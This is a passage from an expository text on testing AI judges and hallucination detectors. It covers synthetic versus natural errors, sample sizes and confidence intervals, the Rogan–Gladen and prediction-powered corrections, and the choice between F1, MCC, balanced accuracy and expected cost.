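Sinha set a new threshold for each test set, so the table doesn't show how the detector would perform if someone set the threshold on swapped answers and then used the detector in practice. The published averages allow a rough estimate. The threshold for swapped answers was 0.474, while false answers in HaluEval scored 0.33 on average. If those scores follow a bell curve, the detector would have caught only about one in six of the false answers. The user would have seen few false alarms and might have thought the detector was working.

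Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, which is questionable because ChatGPT wrote them on request. Belikova and Rykov class them as synthetic, and Ren and colleagues object to HaluEval because people don't ordinarily ask chatbots for false answers. The sharpest contrast in the table is therefore between crude fakes and careful ones. WikiBio and RAGTruth contain natural errors, but their false-positive rates are rough. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 true answers, and at most 19 of the 238 WikiBio biographies (about 8%) were free of errors.

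The careful fakes were still useful for comparing judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, caught 67% of the false HaluEval answers while flagging 7% of the true ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity detector would have flagged about 78% of the true answers to catch the same share of false ones. Yet a rule based on length would have beaten them both on much of HaluEval. Fakes that are hard for one kind of judge can be easy for another because judges look at different features.

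### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers had identified this problem by 1978, when the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that new diagnostic tests often looked good because investigators had tried them on the wrong people. It is easy to distinguish patients with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers, but doctors need a test that works on patients with early disease and on patients who have similar symptoms from another cause. The resulting error is called spectrum bias.

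In a 1999 *JAMA* paper, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared studies of the same medical tests. Studies that took known patients and healthy people as separate groups overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio divides the odds that a sick person tests positive by the odds that a healthy person does. A threefold overestimate would make a test that catches 84% of cases and wrongly flags 16% of healthy people appear to catch 90% and wrongly flag 10%.

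Swapped answers are easy to recognize as false and textbook facts as true, much as advanced cancers are easy to tell apart from healthy volunteers. A test that combines the two will overstate the judge's accuracy on both false and true items.

### Fakes that are mostly true

One way to make a fake harder to detect is to leave the most noticeable part of the claim true. Suppose a report shows that a drug cut deaths from 12% to 8%, and that an older drug did better. An ordinary fake would change the 8% to 18%. A harder one would give both figures correctly but add that the new drug outperformed the old one. A judge that checks only the figures will accept it.

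Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built about 200 such fakes for each of three sets of scientific claims, based on clinical trials, tables and charts. GPT-5-mini broke each true claim down into observed facts, relationships between them and conclusions. It then corrupted a relationship or a conclusion and left the observed facts alone. Human reviewers removed claims that were ambiguous or had accidentally stayed true. All eight commercial models in the study caught fewer of these than of the ordinary fakes. The results for charts show some of the largest drops:

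| Judge | True claims rejected | Ordinary fakes caught | Harder fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.4% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 21.1% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.4% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

Newer models have replaced these, but the comparison between Claude and Gemini is still useful. Claude caught 22 percentage points more of the harder fakes than Gemini, but also rejected 23 points more of the true claims. Liu and colleagues found that stricter instructions moved Gemini's error rates towards Claude's, and concluded that the two models differed in threshold rather than ability. GPT-5-mini has the best balance in the table, but it also wrote the harder fakes, which may have helped it.

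True claims need the same treatment as the fakes. When Liu and colleagues tested true claims that had the same layered structure, the models accepted them more often than ordinary true claims. Part of the drop in accuracy on the harder fakes may therefore occur because the models accept layered claims more readily, whether or not they are true.

### Checking that the fakes are false

Subtler alterations are more likely to leave a statement true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested whether language models would try to prove false theorems. GPT-5-mini altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, guided by the official solution or a vetted one. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then reviewed every altered statement, rewording some and discarding others. A second reviewer looked at 100 of them and thought two were too obviously false and one might be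 true.

Three more mistakes were found after the first release. One altered statement merely rephrased the original theorem. Another weakened a bound, and the weaker claim was also true. The third was about a game whose rule for ending could be read in a way that made the statement trivially true. Petrov and colleagues removed all three, leaving 501 problems. These mistakes were few, but the statements had known solutions and an expert had examined each one. Sets of fakes about news or medicine, where the facts are less definite, probably contain more such mistakes.

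A true statement among the fakes punishes the judge that recognises it. If a share e of the supposed fakes is really true, a judge with detection rate D and false-positive rate F will get:

measured detection rate = (1 − e) × D + e × F

If e is 5%, a judge that catches 98% of fakes and flags 2% of true items would appear to catch only 93.2% of fakes, and a perfect judge would appear to catch 95%. As with errors among the true items, the best judges' scores fall the most, and the remedy is similar. An expert re-examines the fakes that several good judges accepted, along with some that they flagged. For an altered statement, the expert should see the original next to it and be able to say which fact makes the new version false.

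### Building a better false half

Pairs of items that differ in one fact remove many clues, because topic, length and style stay almost the same. Some clues can remain. For example, if every false version is made by adding "not", that word marks the fakes, so some true items should contain the "not" and their false versions should omit it.

If the judge works from a source, the tester can use each claim twice. Schuster and colleagues paired the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a real biography that supported it and with an invented one that called him American. They did the same for the opposite claim. Every claim in the full set is then supported once and refuted once, so a judge can't do better than chance by reading the claim alone. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER to 58.7% on the new pairs. A judge may also fail on these pairs because it relies on its memory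 instead of the invented source, which is an error if its job is to check claims against the source it was given.

When a model has to write the false items, the same model should write the true ones under the same instructions, so that its style appears in both. A tester can give it correct facts for half the items and altered facts for the other half, and ask for one sentence about each fact.

Using several models to write the fakes shows whether a judge has learned patterns specific to one model. Lin and colleagues trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had planted in peer reviews, then tested them on errors planted by a Mistral model and a Llama model. The scores hardly changed, with F1 moving by 0.02 or less on average in the first of three tasks. But all three models had followed the same list of error types and the same procedure. Even the best of these detectors raised many false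 alarms on real reviews. The instructions given to the models should therefore vary too.

A test still needs a sample of natural errors. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector, trained only on planted errors, that looks for invented detail in images restored by AI. Its AUC was 91% on planted errors that contradicted the original measurement, 77% on planted errors that were consistent with it, and 73% on errors that restoration programs had made themselves. The paper counts this as successful transfer, which is fair, since 73% is well above guessing, but the 91% alone would have greatly overstated how well the detector finds natural errors.

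The natural sample can be much smaller than the synthetic set, but the results should list its detection rate separately. If 20 natural errors are pooled with 500 planted ones, a judge that catches every planted error but misses all 20 natural ones still scores 96%.

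## Sizing the test and estimating errors in real use

A small test gives only a rough idea of a judge's error rates. For ChatGPT's false-positive rate on 20 true headlines, the 95% interval is 8% to 42%. Intervals calculated this way contain the real rate about 95% of the time.

### How many items a test needs

The Wilson interval works well even for small samples. For x flags among n items, it is:

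(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)

The table shows what a tester can conclude about the false-positive rate from different numbers of true items:

| True items tested | Judge flags none | Judge flags 5% | Judge flags 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–15% | 1–24% | 8–42% |
| 100 | 0–3% | 2–11% | 13–29% |
| 400 | 0–0.75% | 3.3–7.6% | 16–24% |
| 1,000 | 0–0.3% | 3.8–6.5% | 18–23% |

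The second column uses a shortcut called the rule of three. If the real false-positive rate is F, the chance of no false positives in n true items is (1 − F)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when F is about 3/n. (Two-sided intervals allow only 2.5% at each end, which gives about 3.7/n.) A judge that flags one true item in ten would still flag none of 20 true items 12% of the time.

A developer who wants to promise a false-positive rate below 1% needs to test the judge on at least 300 true items without a false alarm. If the judge flags one, the developer needs about 475 in total. Halving the width of a confidence interval usually takes about four times as many items.

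These figures assume that the items are independent, but ten claims from one article are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had the same problem when it used a judge to decide whether different reviewers of the same scientific papers had made similar points. It calculated its intervals by drawing 82 whole papers at random, with repeats, 10,000 times, so that all the pairs of points from one paper stayed together.

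### Dividing the items between true and false

The detection rate is measured only on false items and the false-positive rate only on true ones, so the precision of each depends on how many items of that kind the test includes. Suppose a tester has room for 200 items, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. With 100 items of each kind, both rates have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With 180 false items and 20 true ones, the margin on the detection rate shrinks to about 4 points, but the margin on the false-positive rate grows to about 13. An equal split is a sound default for a tester who needs both rates and doesn't yet know which will be worse.

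An uneven split makes sense when one rate has to meet a strict limit, such as the 1% above, or when one kind of item is scarce. A tester with only 20 natural errors should use all of them and can still add hundreds of sound items, as Lin and colleagues did with peer reviews.

A test can use equal numbers of true and false items even if false items are rare in real use. If 1% of real items are false, a test that copied this share would need 10,000 items to include 100 false ones. The tester can instead measure the error rate on each half separately, then weight the two rates by the real shares of true and false items. The items in each half still have to resemble those in real use.

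### What the rates mean in use

The next table follows the same judge, with 90% detection and 10% false positives, through 10,000 real items:

| Share of items that are false | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Accepted items that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.1% |

As false items become rarer, precision falls, but an accepted item becomes more likely to be true.

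Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes precision uncertain too. If the 10% came from ten false alarms in 100 true items, the real rate could be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%. If one item in ten is false, precision could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

A judge that detects 90% of false items would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach 90% precision when 1% of items are false. Confirming that rate would require testing about 3,000 true items without a false alarm.

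Some real uses are even harder because the content being sought is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a sample every day. If 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

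Small changes in the false-positive rate can also look like trends. If the model detects 90% of violations and violations stay at 0.1%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase the flagged share from 0.19% to 0.29%. When a measurement jumps, Pinterest has the model label the same sample again and sends the most influential flags to human experts before accepting the increase as real.

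### Correcting a count of flags

People often use a judge to estimate how much of something is false, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that contain errors. The share of items it flags, A, is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. If p is the real share of false items, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then:

A = p × D + (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

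p = (A − F) / (D − F)

Suppose 5% of items are false, and the judge flags 90% of false items and 20% of true ones. It flags 4.5% of all items correctly and 19% wrongly, or 23.5% in total, which is nearly five times the true rate. The correction gives (23.5 − 20) / (90 − 20), which is 5%.

Someone who has tested the judge only on fakes knows D but not F. If they assume F is zero, they will calculate 23.5 / 90, or 26%. This "correction" makes the estimate worse because it accounts for the fakes the judge missed but not for the far more numerous false alarms.

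The raw count is too high when the real share of false items is below F / (F + 1 − D), which is 67% for this judge, and too low when the share is above that. At that share, the two kinds of error cancel.

This explains a result in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which used an automatic classifier to look for security flaws in skills, the add-on packages that extend what AI agents can do. In a labelled sample, the classifier flagged 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and 8 of 137 harmless ones. It flagged 26.1% of skills overall, and correcting for its errors changed this only to 26.5%. The change was small because this classifier's false positives and missed vulnerable skills cancel out when 25% of skills are vulnerable, and the real share happened to be close to that. The paper instead credits the low false-positive rate, but if the classifier had flagged 10% of skills, the same error rates would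 have reduced the estimate to about 5.4%.

Pinterest normally reports the raw figure and applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged share. Below that level, false alarms make up less than about a tenth of all flags. The rule is sensible for rare violations, but it doesn't cover a judge that misses most of the false items.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

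The correction relies on three estimates: the flagged share and the two rates. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty in all three. With flags as the positive class, and n items in use, the margin is approximately:

1.96 × √[A(1 − A)/n + p² × D(1 − D)/n(false) + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/n(true)] / (D − F)

Here n(false) and n(true) are the numbers of labelled items used to measure D and F. The full version adds one flag and one acceptance to each labelled group, makes a similar adjustment to the items in use, and moves the interval's centre slightly. In 10,000 simulated runs with 200 labelled items, the interval contained the real value about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the raw count almost never did.

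The margin can be large even when the judge has processed thousands of items. The next table applies the full version to the example above, with 10,000 items in use and 23.5% of them flagged:

| Labelled false items | Labelled true items | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5% | 0–14.1% |
| 36 | 164 | 5% | 0–12.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 5% | 0–9.6% |
| 180 | 820 | 5% | 0.9–8.8% |

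The uneven splits do better because most of the items in use are true, so an error in the false-positive rate affects the estimate far more than an error in the detection rate. They follow Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

false items ÷ true items ≈ (share flagged ÷ share accepted) × √(miss rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The miss rate is 1 − D. In the example, the rule gives (23.5 ÷ 76.5) × √(10 ÷ 20), or about 0.22. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten items of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the rule to divide the remaining labels. They derived the rule for judges with error rates near zero, so it is only approximate here. A more lopsided split would narrow the interval slightly, but it would leave very few false items for measuring the detection rate.

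A tester can choose the proportions of true and false items only when it is already known which items are which, as in a collected test set. A random sample from real use contains whatever proportions turn up.

### When people could simply count

People who can label 200 items may not need the judge to estimate the share that are false. If they labelled 200 random items from the example and found ten false, the interval for that share would be about 3% to 9%. This is narrower than the corrected judge's interval with 200 labels and close to its interval with 1,000.

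Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels alone. A judge that catches 90% of false items and wrongly flags 10% of true ones does so only if between 17% and 83% of items are false, even if it can process an unlimited number of items. At 95% and 5%, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. None of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Votes about quality are partly a matter of taste, so judges may do better on questions with definite answers.

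Correction can add enough noise to make a good result worse. When GPT-4.1 ranked six models on the Chatbot Arena data, its raw scores gave the right order in 86 of 100 trials. After a correction based on 10% of the human labels, only 46 trials gave the right order. With 40% of the labels, correction raised the number of trials with the right order from 61 to 75.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend a different way to combine a judge with human labels, called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the items in use to measure how much the judge overcounts false ones. If the judge flagged 47 of 200 sampled items as false but only ten of the 200 were, it overcounted by 18.5 percentage points. If it also flagged 23.5% of the remaining items, subtracting 18.5 points gives an estimate that 5% of them are false.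 A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when its verdicts carry little information.

The next table uses Chen and colleagues' formulas to compare the methods. It assumes 200 randomly chosen human labels and another 10,000 items that only the judge has seen:

| Method | 5% of items false; 90% detection, 20% false positives | 50% of items false; 90% detection, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
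| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±7.9 points | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points | ±4.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points | ±4.2 points |

The judge adds almost nothing to the human labels in the first case, where two of the three methods make the estimate worse, but it helps considerably in the second. PPI++ is the best choice in both cases, provided the labelled items are a random sample of the items in use.

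The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when the share of false items in the labelled set differs from the share in real use. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the judge's error rates and the real share of false items, and varied the share in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased when the two shares differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct. A tester can therefore measure a judge's error rates on a balanced set and apply them to a stream of items that are mostly true.

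### When the error rates don't carry over

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge has the same detection rate and false-positive rate in use as on the labelled items. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that either assumption is false, so it can be narrow and still badly wrong.

The first assumption may not hold for new material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check whether products recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. Compared with a person's labels, Claude was wrong about 2.3% of films, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. Error rates measured on films would have been nearly useless for toys, even though the task and judge were the same.

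The correction can also fail easily when false items are rare, as it did for films. For three of the four models, it gave a negative share of invented films. Ravikumar attributes this to the labelled set, which contained only three invented films, but the published figures suggest that the cause was the estimated false-positive rate. Claude's one error on films appears to have been rejecting one of 40 real ones, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. It had flagged only 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% of the three models' recommendations, so subtracting 2.5% gives a negative number. Because the 2.5% estimate rests on a single error, the true rate could have been far lower. The study sensibly kept the raw figures as its main result.

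Often nobody has checked whether the error rates measured in a test hold in real use. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, then applied the resulting correction to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs from two human reviewers, but the labelled set had none. The paper calls its assumption about these pairs "plausible but untested". Labelling even 50 of them would have been a useful check.

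If error rates differ between groups, such as short and long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring and correcting each group separately, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each group is. Dobi and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring error rates on a subset of the same daily sample they use to estimate violations. Rates measured on a convenient set of old examples could be wrong if the most viewed posts are harder to judge.

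### Comparing two models with one correction

Comparisons between models are especially prone to error, because a judge may make different errors on each model's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read two smaller models' solutions, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

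On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's solutions and used them to correct both models' scores:

| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Shared correction | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |

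The correction made a wrong answer much worse, and its 95% intervals were entirely below zero. Mistral rejected 25% of Gemma's correct solutions but only 1% of Qwen's. If the judge's error rates are assumed to be the same for both models, the correction divides the raw difference by D − F (Youden's J). J was 0.38 for Mistral on Qwen's work, so the correction multiplied the false lead by 2.6.

Some of the rejections may have been fair, since the judges assessed the reasoning while the labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. A model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. But the comparison was supposed to measure accuracy, and this doesn't make it a valid measure.

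Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the resulting estimate was almost uninformative. With Mistral as judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because Mistral could barely tell which of Gemma's solutions were right. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times the real figure.

A visible difference in error rates is a good reason not to share a correction between models, but seeing no difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in Mistral's J included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Anyone comparing models should label some of each model's output, especially if the gap between them is small.

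### A check that never flagged anything

The correction cannot recover errors from a judge that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, including problems with the step where customers confirm their orders.

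When A is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number for any judge better than guessing. If the check never flags anything, D and F are also zero, and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Only human review could show that there were defects.

This was mostly a failure of software design. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored each conversation and could describe suspected bugs, but the developers had not connected its scores to the check. In a later set of 220 conversations, it described a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed every one. The zero is therefore weak evidence of how well the language model itself could find defects.

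Connecting the two would not necessarily have produced a good judge. The language model reported suspected bugs in 57% of conversations. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. People can overlook defects, but the gap suggests that many of the model's reports were false alarms. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the model's false-positive rate.

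The missing false-positive rate can change the estimate considerably. If a check flags 10% of conversations and catches only 20% of the faulty ones, the corrected share of faulty conversations is 50% with no false positives, but 33% with a false-positive rate of 5%. When the detection rate (D) and the false-positive rate (F) are close, a small error in either can change the estimate by many percentage points.

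### Two judges with different counts

A second judge can reveal that something is wrong, but it doesn't give either judge's error rate. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. They split some of these answers into 2,000 claims and had two judges check whether comments from the retrieved discussions supported them. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model built for this task, called 28.8% of the claims unsupported, compared with 11.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

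The published percentages give the full breakdown:

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 174 claims | 402 claims |
| MiniCheck: supported | 46 claims | 1,378 claims |

Both judges flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The true rate of unsupported claims could be below 8.7% if both judges reject supported claims that paraphrase the comments loosely, or above 31.1% if both accept unsupported claims that sound plausible. Goyal and colleagues rightly conclude that the true rate "cannot be identified" from these results.

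An average score for the judge would not settle the matter either. MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on a public benchmark, which means that D − F is about 55 points. Even if this held for Reddit Answers, the corrected share would depend on how the errors were divided:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 16% |
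| 28% | 83% | 1.5% |

All three rows have the same balanced accuracy and the same 28.8% of claims flagged. The correction needs both error rates, not just their average.

Both judges flagged a higher share of financial claims than of claims on any other topic, 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Goyal and colleagues suggest that differences between topics may be more reliable than the overall rates. They may be right, but financial claims could also be harder for both judges to check.

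A modest amount of human labelling would narrow the range. People could check a random sample from each of the four groups of claims, multiply the unsupported share in each sample by the size of its group, and add up the results. The group that both judges accepted needs checking too, because it contains 69% of the claims. If 5% of those were unsupported, they would add 69 claims to the total, which is more than the number that only GPT-4o-mini flagged.

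## Choosing the figures and writing the report

Testers usually want a single number for comparing judges, but the common summary figures can put the same judges in different orders.

### Six figures from the same counts

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and Youden's J all come straight from the two error rates, and accuracy also needs the mix of items. F1 combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed fakes)

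Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for fake items and the F1 for true items. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the correct labels and the judge's verdicts. It runs from −1 to +1 and is about 0 for a judge that guesses at random.

The next table applies these figures to a test with 500 false and 500 true items. The sceptical, even-handed and permissive judges are examples from *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022).

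| Judge | False items flagged | True items flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 50 points |
| Even-handed | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50 points |
| Permissive | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 50 points |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 points |

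Balanced accuracy is the same as accuracy here because the two halves are equal. (For the judge that flags everything, the MCC formula gives 0 divided by 0, which people usually count as 0.)

The judge that flags everything has the same F1 as the permissive one, which never flags a true item, because the formula leaves out the true items a judge correctly accepts. The judge that caught 95 fakes, missed 5 and raised 30 false alarms has an F1 of 0.84 whether those false alarms came from 100 true items or from 10,000, although its false-positive rate would be 30% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. F1 also rises with the share of fakes. On a fact-checking archive in which 91% of claims are false, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.95.

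The same judge, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%, gets these figures on different mixes:

| Share of false items | Accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 82.5% | 65 points |
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 82.5% | 65 points |
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 82.5% | 65 points |

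Only balanced accuracy and J stay the same. They contain the same information, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

### The case for MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020) warn in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that accuracy and F1 can look inflated on uneven sets. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also prefer MCC to J. They argue mainly that a high MCC guarantees four things: the judge gets most false items right, it gets most true items right, most of its flags are right, and most of the items it accepts are true. A high J guarantees only three of these.

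In one of their examples, a medical test catches 100 of 101 sick people and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 healthy ones. J is 94 points, but only 2% of the positive results are right. MCC is 0.14, low enough for a reader to notice the problem.

The warning appears only because sick people are as rare in that data as in the population. On an evenly split test set, the same test would have an MCC of 0.94. Chicco and colleagues themselves say it may be best to ignore MCC when the mix in a test set is arbitrary, and they recommend J for comparing results from different sets. Most test sets for AI judges have an arbitrary mix, so it is safer to calculate and report the precision expected in real use.

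MCC can also be higher for a biased judge. In the table of four judges, the sceptical and permissive ones have a higher MCC than the even-handed one, although all three have the same J. Ferrer shows that this follows from the formula, where p is the share of false items and A the share that the judge flags:

MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (A(1 − A))]

For a given J and p, MCC is lowest when the judge flags half of the items, so lopsided verdicts score higher. Ferrer sees no reason to prefer them, but there is a reason when the judge is used to compare models.

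### Two judges at 8.3% prevalence

Collot and colleagues use a real example from December 2025 to argue for balanced accuracy. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which contained one. The MCC figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged (of 83) | 63 | 47 |
| Harmless responses flagged (of 917) | 133 | 69 |
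| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| Youden's J | 61 points | 49 points |

Judge B has higher accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%, more than either judge.

Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rules. As with the judges of student code, if a judge has the same error rates for both models, the measured difference between them is the real difference multiplied by J. Judge A measures a real difference of 10 points as 6.1 points, and Judge B measures it as 4.9.

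A larger measured difference isn't always easier to detect, because false alarms add random noise. Suppose one model breaks the rules in 5% of its responses and another in 10%, and each judge sees 1,000 responses from each model. Judge A would flag about 17.6% of the first model's responses and 20.6% of the second's, and Judge B about 10.0% and 12.4%. Either judge would put the models in the right order about 96% of the time. This is consistent with their almost equal MCCs, since MCC in effect divides J by the noise.

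The judge with the higher J can even be the worse one for this purpose. Collot and colleagues also compare the judge that catches 20% of violations without any false alarms with one that catches 25% but wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless items. They prefer the second because its J is 22.5 points, against 20 for the first. But if two models had violation rates of 15% and 25%, and each judge saw 500 responses from each model, the first judge would rank the models correctly about 95% of the time and the second about 92%.

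The paper's broader evidence comes from a simulation of 100,000 cases. Each case had three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. A metric succeeded if the judge that scored highest on it was also the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
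| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy kept its advantage at every test-set size in the simulation, and the advantage was largest when violations were rare. But the simulation drew each judge's detection rate and false-positive rate independently from anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy is particularly good at identifying such judges, so its advantage would probably be smaller among judges that a developer would seriously consider. The simulation did not include MCC.

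Balanced accuracy is a sensible default for choosing between judges when nobody yet knows how common false items will be or how harmful each kind of error will be. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at both error rates as well.

### When one error costs more than the other

J gives the two error *rates* equal weight. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out that this treats individual errors as equally bad only when half of the cases are positive. If 25% of people have a disease, J counts one missed patient as heavily as three healthy people wrongly flagged. If 75% have it, one healthy person wrongly flagged counts as heavily as three missed patients. When 8.3% of cases are violations, one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms.

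Few people who use J have chosen those weights deliberately. The alternative is to state the costs and calculate the expected cost per item:

expected cost = p × (1 − D) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm

Here are the costs for Judges A and B per 1,000 responses, counting each false alarm as 1:

| Cost of a miss | Judge A | Judge B | Flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 105 | 83 |
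| 2 | 173 | 141 | 166 |
| 10 | 333 | 429 | 830 |

Each row has a different winner. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, it is cheapest to use neither judge. Judge B is best when a miss costs between about 1.5 and 4 times as much as a false alarm, and Judge A is best above that. (Above about 39 times, it would be cheaper to flag everything.)

Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, argues that expected cost should replace F1 and MCC. She suggests dividing it by the expected cost of the best constant answer, so that a judge scoring above 1 is worse than no judge. With equal costs for both kinds of error, Judge A scores 1.84 and Judge B scores 1.27. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of expected cost. Accuracy weights all errors equally, while balanced accuracy weights errors on each kind of item in inverse proportion to how common that kind is.

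The weight given to each kind of error can also change which model ranks higher. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which language models picked out relevant papers for a medical review. Of about 4,500 papers, 172 were relevant. One model found 47 of them and wrongly included 82 others, while a smaller model found 82 and wrongly included 281. Both had an MCC of 0.29, and the first was more accurate. But if missing a relevant paper is ten times as bad as including an irrelevant one, the smaller model does better, with a weighted error total of 1,181 against 1,332. Of the four models the paper compared in detail, the most accurate, at 96.2%, found no relevant papers.

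The relative harm of misses and false alarms is often a matter of opinion. Among the studies that Madeyski and colleagues reviewed, one counted a missed paper as 30 times as bad as an unnecessary one, while others set a target for the detection rate instead. A tester who doesn't know how to weigh the errors can report the ratio at which the choice of judge changes. Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed violation is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and readers can decide whether it is. When a flag can lead to an accusation, it may be simpler to set a limit on the false-positive rate and compare the judges' detection rates within that limit.

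### How to count "unsure"

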